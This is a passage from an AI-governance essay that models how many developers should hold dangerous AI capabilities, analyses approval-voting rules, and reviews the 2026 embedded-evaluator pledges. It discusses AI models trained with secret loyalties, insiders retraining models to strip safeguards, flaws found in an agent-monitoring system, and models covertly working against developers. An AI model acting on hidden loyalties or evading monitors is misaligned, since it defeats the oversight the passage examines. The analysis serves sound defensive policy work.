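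If *p* is 5%, the best number is one, because a second holder adds 0.0475 in misuse risk, nearly five times the power-grab risk it removes. If *p* is 0.1%, the best number is seven, because each new holder adds so little misuse risk that it is worth reducing even a small remaining risk of a power grab.

The best number of holders changes well before *p* reaches 5%. It is three at 1.2% and one at 1.4%, and nobody could tell a company with a 1.0% chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a 1.4% chance. Near those values, the choice between one and four holders isn't very important, since four are only 13% better than one in the table. The choice matters much more at a *p* of 0.1%, where a single holder is about six times as bad as seven.

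### How other assumptions change the answer

Some people think a successful power grab would be much worse than any single act of misuse because it could be permanent. If *C* is 10 instead of 1 and *p* is still 1%, the best number of holders rises from four to seven. The total loss falls from 0.510 with one holder to 0.082 with seven. Each additional holder adds as much misuse as before, but now reduces the expected loss from a power grab by ten times as much. The formula contains *C* and *a* only as a product, so the answer would be the same if power grabs were ten times as common instead of ten times as bad.

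Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect. Suppose a common failure has a 20% chance of disabling all the other holders during an attempted power grab. The chance that nobody blocks the attempt is then 0.2 + 0.8(1 − *b*)^(*n* − 1) instead of (1 − *b*)^(*n* − 1). With *C* back at 1 and *p* at 1%, the best number of holders falls from four to one.

A plotter now succeeds at least 20% of the time, so adding possible plotters cancels out nearly all of the extra protection. The loss from power grabs is 0.0500 with one holder, 0.0492 with three and 0.0502 with four. The loss from misuse keeps rising as holders are added, so the total loss goes from 0.060 with one holder to 0.090 with four. Even if power grabs are ten times as bad, one holder is still slightly better than three. A 5% chance of common failure is enough to make one holder as good as any larger number.

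The effect of the blocking probability is less obvious. The table gives the best number of holders for different values of *b* and *p*, with *M* and *C* at 1, *a* at 5% and no common failure. The total loss is in brackets.

| Blocking probability | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.3 | 1 (0.100) | 1 (0.060) | 16 (0.020) |
| b = 0.6 | 1 (0.100) | 4 (0.052) | 7 (0.008) |
| b = 0.9 | 1 (0.100) | 2 (0.030) | 4 (0.004) |

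At a *p* of 1%, the best number of holders rises from one to four and then falls to two as blocking improves. When holders rarely stop one another, having several isn't worth the added misuse. When they are fairly good at it, a few are worth having, and when they are very good, one rival provides nearly enough protection. At a *p* of 0.1%, the best number under weak blocking is sixteen, because it takes that many to provide the protection of four holders who are good at blocking.

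In the top right corner of the table, the total loss rises before it falls as holders are added. With *b* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.1%, it is 0.051 with one holder, 0.076 with three and 0.020 with sixteen. Somebody who started with one holder and added others one at a time, checking after each whether the loss had fallen, would stop immediately. Choosing three as a compromise between one and sixteen would be worse than either. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model has the same problem.

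All these calculations assume that *p*, *a* and *b* stay the same however many holders there are. But developers may take fewer precautions in a crowded race, as Armstrong and colleagues argue. Suppose *p* is 1% for a single holder and each additional holder raises everyone's *p* by 0.1 percentage points. With *b* at 0.6, the best number of holders falls from four to three. If each additional holder raises *p* by 0.2 points, the best number is one.

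Having only one holder could also cause problems. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if the United States seemed about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, its adversaries might attack first, even if the threat was not real. They discuss how the United States could convincingly promise restraint. One difficulty is that intentions change. Officials come and go, and an adversary may expect those in charge to become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

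If they are right, *a* may be higher for a sole holder than for one of several. With *p* at 5% and *b* at 0.6, one holder was best. But if a sole holder were twice as likely to attempt a power grab as each of two rivals, two would be better, with a total loss of 0.138 instead of 0.150. The formula also leaves out the possible war. A second American company would do little to prevent it, because the adversary fears the country rather than the company. Two holders in different countries could therefore be much safer than two in the same one.

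### Why no government could use the number

Nobody has measured *p*, *a* or *b*, and the available evidence is consistent with very different answers. Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts, for example, is consistent with a *p* of either 2.4% or 0.24% over five years, depending on how many holders share the risk. If the other numbers stay the same, the optimal number of holders is one at 2.4% and six at 0.24%. Historical coups don't provide a value for *b*, and military strength is a poor substitute. According to Sagan, Egypt's air force had more than twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel's in June 1967, but it parked most of them wing to wing and ended its dawn patrols at 7:30 every morning. Israel attacked at 7:45 and destroyed nearly all of Egypt's air force within hours. A company with an excellent model could similarly fail to stop a rival that had studied its habits.

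Using middle values for unknown quantities can give the wrong answer. Suppose an official thinks *p* is equally likely to be 5%, 1% or 0.1%. Using the middle value gives four holders as the best number. But the average loss across all three values is 0.089 with four holders and 0.070 with one, so one is better. Four holders would add more loss if *p* were 5% than they would avoid in the other two cases. If *C* were much larger, having several holders would again give the lower average loss.

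No one could measure the size of *C* relative to *M*. A government has to judge how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with, say, an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people. People who agree on every probability may still disagree about that, and their disagreement can change the best number of holders from four to seven. Presenting such a number as a technical finding would be misleading.

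The formula also treats all holders as identical, but real holders differ. Suppose that only one holder might ever attempt a power grab, and that the others are as good at blocking and as likely to cause misuse as before. The best arrangement is then three holders, including the possible plotter, with a total loss of 0.038. The lowest loss for any number of identical holders is 0.052. It can therefore be more useful to consider who the second and third holders are than whether to add a fourth.

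Differences in capability also matter. Waltz thought that smaller states couldn't match a superpower by combining their nuclear forces, because the quality of warheads, detection and command matters more than the number of weapons. The blocking model instead assumes that each extra holder adds an independent chance of stopping a plot. But ten companies that are all a year behind the leader may fail for the same reason, and they would then provide no more protection than one.

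Governments can only partly control the number of holders. Suppose the best number is four and a government licenses four developers, but three more catch up through theft, imitation or their own research. With *p* at 1%, the total loss with seven holders is 0.069, which is worse than with one. The government might have done better to license fewer and expect others to catch up. But restricting access achieves less once a capability has spread. If a hundred people who can neither block nor attempt a power grab already have it, and each has a 1% chance of misusing it, a catastrophe is likely with or without another licensed developer. The best number of licensed holders then rises from four to five, even though the world is far more dangerous.

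The optimal number also depends on the capability and changes over time. For a model that finds software flaws, *p* might start at 5%, fall to 1% as defenders repair the most important systems, and eventually reach 0.1%. The optimal number would then rise from one to four and then to seven, which is roughly the pattern of the staged releases in 2026. For a model that can design a pathogen, *p* might not fall for decades, if ever. One model may have both abilities, so a single number for it would be too high for pathogen design and too low for finding software flaws. New models can also raise *p* again before anyone has calculated the number for the previous one.

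### Which changes raise or lower the best number

Some conclusions don't require exact values. In the model, making power grabs worse or more common never lowers the best number of holders, whatever the other values are. A higher chance of common failure never raises it, and neither does a higher chance of misuse per holder, unless misuse is already close to certain. A government that learns that developers' safeguards are weaker than it thought therefore has a reason to allow fewer developers, even if it never knew the best number.

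Better blocking has no consistent effect on the optimal number of holders, but it always reduces the loss when there is more than one. The same goes for removing a common failure. With four holders and a 20% chance of common failure, removing that chance lowers the total loss from 0.090 to 0.052, while cutting the number of holders to one without removing it lowers the loss only to 0.060. If a government can make holders more independent of one another, that may help more than getting their number right, but it would have to give up some control over them.

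The formula is also more useful for judging a particular newcomer than for choosing a total. Adding a holder is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from power grabs by more than it increases the expected loss from misuse. In the first example, with four holders, a fifth that is as likely to plot as the others is worth adding only if its chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse is below about 0.67%. If it would never plot, the limit rises to 0.80%. The difference is small because four holders already block most attempts. With only one holder, the limit is about 1.0% for a newcomer as likely to plot as the first and about 3.0% for one that would never plot.

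## Can access be shared without letting each holder act alone?

The formula for the best number of holders assumes that every holder can use the model without asking anyone and can also try to stop the others. A government or developer can separate these abilities by choosing how many people may start a dangerous action, how many must approve it and how many can observe it. For a model that can design viruses, one laboratory might be able to run it, three of five named officials might have to approve each use, and twenty auditors might read the records.

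The risk of misuse depends mainly on how many people can start an action alone, while the chance of stopping a power grab depends more on how many people can see it coming and intervene. People can do that without being able to design a virus. Requiring approval from other people can reduce both dangers, because a careless user would have to convince them and a plotter would have to recruit them.

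In the earlier example, four full holders had a total expected loss of 0.052. Suppose instead that only one holder can use the model, and three observers can't but are as good at blocking a power grab as full holders would be. The loss falls to 0.013, since only one holder could misuse the model or plot with it. This is the best case, because real observers may leak what they see or fail to understand it.

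### Voting on a dangerous action

Under a group approval rule, an action needs the consent of a set number of holders. Suppose five holders judge each proposal independently, with the 15.9% error rate from the model of the curse. If *k* of them must approve, the chance that a harmful action goes ahead is:

P = Σ C(5, j) · 0.159^j · 0.841^(5 − j), summed from j = k to 5

C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders out of five. Under majority approval, a harmful action passes if at least three holders wrongly approve it. Exactly three do so 2.8% of the time, four 0.3% and all five 0.01%, for a total of 3.1%. For a good action, each holder's probability of approving is 0.841 instead of 0.159.

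| Approvals needed | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action goes ahead | Harmful action goes ahead if two of the five approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.4% |

Requiring three approvals instead of one prevents most of the harm and blocks very few good actions. As Bostrom and colleagues explain, a majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one very optimistic member can't decide the outcome. Unanimity prevents almost all the remaining harm but blocks more than half of the good actions. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, three approvals work best. Four are better once harmful proposals outnumber good ones by about five to one, and unanimity is better only above about 150 to one.

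These results assume that the group votes once. If a developer can keep resubmitting a harmful proposal and the holders judge it afresh each time, the proposal has a 27% chance of winning at least one of ten majority votes. A voting rule therefore needs to limit repeat votes to cases where someone has new evidence.

Collusion weakens the rule further. The last column of the table shows what happens if two members approve everything, perhaps as part of a plot. A majority then requires only one of the three honest members to approve by mistake. If three members collude, they can pass anything by majority, but a rule requiring four approvals would still make them persuade another member.

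Shared errors have a similar effect. If the holders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority approves a harmful action about 11% of the time instead of 3.1%, and all five approve it about 1.5% of the time instead of 0.01%. Five officials who all rely on one developer's safety report may therefore provide much less protection than the table suggests. Approvers may also become careless because they expect the others to find any problem. If carelessness raised each approver's error rate to 30%, a majority would approve 16% of harmful actions, about as many as one careful person would approve alone.

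The rule also does not bind people outside the group. In the early 2000s, some people worried that two published studies might help somebody make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals responded by agreeing to screen papers for information easy to misuse, according to Bostrom and colleagues. An author rejected by one of these journals could still try a journal that had not joined. Bostrom and colleagues also describe how the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret until the late 1970s, when perhaps only four governments knew it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it. A unanimity rule among the four governments would not have stopped them. National laws leave a similar gap, because the country most optimistic about a technology can allow what the others forbid.

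### Who should have which capability

Forethought compares what happens if no one, one actor, several trusted actors or everyone can use a dangerous capability. It considers the risk of a coup and the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries will get the capability. Giving it to everyone prevents exclusive access but arms terrorists. Forethought strongly advises against giving it to only one actor, because that makes the risk of a coup very high. It generally recommends sharing capabilities too dangerous to publish with several trusted actors, and having more than one of them monitor how the others use them.

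Forethought warns that banning everyone from using a capability can easily leave one person with sole use of it. The model may still have the capability, with only its safeguards preventing people from using it. Anyone who gets past them becomes the only user, because everyone else has obeyed the ban. If five trusted actors already had the capability, that person would face five possible opponents.

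The people best placed to get past the safeguards work for the developer. Technical staff often retrain models for their research, and any retraining could produce a version that breaks the original rules. Since chief executives may also demand an unguarded version, Forethought wants security that even they can't override. A developer could require several people's permission to use an unguarded model, or avoid training one at all. It could also calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store copies in several safe places, so that others could later check whether anyone had altered the model. Testers should then try to defeat the whole system, including by inserting a secret loyalty into the model.

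Forethought's advice differs by capability:

| Capability | Who should be able to use it | Who should approve or observe its use |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and production | Few actors, and no private company acting alone | Bodies from both the executive and the legislature |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who secure AI developers, armed forces and other critical systems, then more people | Several parties, with AI help, who monitor and review its use |
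| AI research and development | Employees from several teams, auditors and government evaluators | Several people who sign off projects that need a lot of computing power |
| Strategy, persuasion and general intellectual work | The public where possible | If not public, company boards, auditors, all political parties and trusted foreign governments |

The advice on strategy is the most permissive, because Forethought thinks wide access would probably not be catastrophic and one actor with superhuman political advice could be very dangerous. If public access would cause too much disruption, trusted actors should get the same access as the head of state and the developer's executives. Equal access to a model isn't enough, though, if a president can run far more copies of it than a legislator can.

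AI research is harder to restrict, since removing a model's safeguards can be part of a plot or part of an honest test of its abilities. Forethought suggests allowing ambiguous work by default, recording it, and later comparing it with the person's official duties. This delays researchers less than requiring permission every time, but it helps only if reviewers find a secret loyalty in one model before the next model inherits it.

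### Dividing control in practice

In a monitored service, customers can start an action and the provider can refuse it, but usually nobody can refuse the provider's actions. An outside body could hold a copy of the records, and the provider's executives could be limited to using the model through the same monitored channel as everyone else.

Developers also need a rule for who can cut off a user, so that a chief executive can't close an auditor's account alone. A developer could let one employee suspend an ordinary customer's account but require three of five approvers, some from outside the company, to suspend a legislature's. The approvers could then withdraw access from a legislative office that misused it, but someone the office was investigating couldn't do so alone.

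Armies could apply similar rules to autonomous weapons. Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from commanding enough of them for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so a general would have to give orders through them, as generals do with soldiers. Or an army could require several people to approve orders to a large group, with more approvals for a bigger change of objective and possibly a court veto over unlawful orders. A court can't review every shot in a battle, so its veto would be more practical for orders that redirect a whole force, such as sending it to the capital. Forethought also proposes a human-controlled off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended.

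Courts and legislatures could observe developers too. Forethought proposes giving information about new capabilities to members of every major party, not just to the executive, and having courts and legislative committees oversee any single national project. If the developer shared redacted documents, independent auditors would need to check that the information was accurate and that the developer had redacted only what it should.

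Buying from several suppliers can work like an approval rule, but only if one supplier's weapons aren't enough for a coup. If each supplier has an independent 2% chance of building a secret loyalty into its weapons, a country with one supplier runs a 2% risk. With five suppliers, the risk falls below 0.01% if a plot needs weapons from at least three of them, but rises to 9.6% if any one supplier's weapons are enough. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, so a government can't assume it's safe to buy a fifth of its weapons from one supplier. Adding suppliers might not make the country safer unless each supplier's share is smaller than that or the weapons monitor one another.

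### The evaluator pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, AI companies promised to add outside observers. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

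Outsiders had already seen some unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see more of the development process. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, had an interest in the idea because it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

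The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 October were still seeking strict editorial control. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

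A week later Anthropic announced that METR had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto the employees' findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

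Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic is paying to evaluate the company, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

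OpenAI's programme followed in November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

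Critics thought this fell short of Altman's pledge of "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and choose which employees they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the programme and thought the assessors credible, also concluded that it didn't meet the pledge. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz found that plausible, so the accord seems to require less than Altman had promised.

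By late November, Anthropic had given one evaluator access close to what it had pledged, and OpenAI had signed agreements for a narrower pilot. The evaluators had produced some useful work. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a small correction that readers with only the public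 version couldn't have made.

The terms described so far let evaluators observe and publish, but not approve or stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. Publication can still put pressure on a company, but OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a software flaw that others could exploit, but it would be dangerous if the problem were the chief executive, who could use the time to hide evidence.

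The assessments are also better suited to finding a disobedient model than a disloyal executive. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive may be doing exactly what the person in charge of the developer intended. Employees might be the first to notice the executive's plan, but Apollo can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. That may be a useful warning, though readers might not know what OpenAI refused to confirm.

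Because METR works inside both companies, its staff may recognise at one a problem they have seen at the other, but a blind spot in METR's methods could leave both exposed. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working at more than one company at a time, to protect trade secrets. It would also reduce this dependence on a few people, provided there were enough qualified evaluators for each company to have its own.

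### Cartels, weak observers and delay

An approval group can become a small group with exclusive access. If any three of five members can authorise the use of a model, three who trust one another can use it to seize power. They can also refuse to admit new members or to approve a competitor's product. The group then resembles the mafia bosses' cartel, except that a formal rule gives it legal authority.

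Forethought describes an extreme version, in which a developer trains AI systems to obey the law and defer to a committee whenever the law is unclear. If the systems were powerful and accepted every ruling, the committee could declare itself the government. Supreme courts already interpret the law, but soldiers would probably ignore a court that baselessly claimed the legislature's powers. Training an AI to predict what the committee would decide in good faith might help, although "good faith" is hard to define. Letting the AI interpret the law's text by itself could instead allow somebody to exploit an unforeseen loophole.

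The group is safer if it can refuse particular actions but cannot issue orders. Its members should also come from institutions that don't answer to the same person, and outsiders should be able to see how they vote. Employees shouldn't need the group's approval to report it to a court or a journalist. These measures don't prevent three members from colluding, but they make collusion less useful and harder to hide.

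Observers may also fail to understand what they see. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, admitted that they lacked "good approaches for understanding/overseeing" many AI agents working together, according to Mother Jones. If three experts struggle to follow a thousand agents, a legislative committee with two technical advisers may have little chance of doing so. Attackers can also target observers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

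Both problems reduce the advantage of replacing holders with observers. Suppose each of the three observers in the first example has a 0.2% chance of leaking something that leads to a catastrophe, and blocks 10% of power grabs instead of 60%. The total loss rises from 0.013 to 0.052, the same as with four full holders. Observers therefore need capable AI to analyse what they see, preferably from a developer they aren't investigating. They don't necessarily need the dangerous capability itself, since an auditor can look for unusual use of computing power without being able to design a weapon.

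Approval takes time, and the delay can do harm. A hospital under cyberattack can't wait for five people in different countries to vote on whether it may use a model to find the flaw in its systems. Forethought also points out that rules which slow people down are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, because the leader can claim to be improving productivity. A safeguard that causes little delay may therefore last longer than a stricter one that people resent.

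One way to limit the delay is to let any one of five holders pause an action once, for two days, after which the group decides. Somebody will wrongly pause a good action 57.8% of the time, so the average delay to good actions is about 1.2 days. If the holders share their estimates during the pause and then follow the average, they approve only 1.3% of harmful actions and reject 1.3% of good ones. A two-day delay would hardly matter before publishing a model's weights, but it would matter a great deal for the hospital, so there one authorised person could repair the flaw immediately and others could review the records the next morning.
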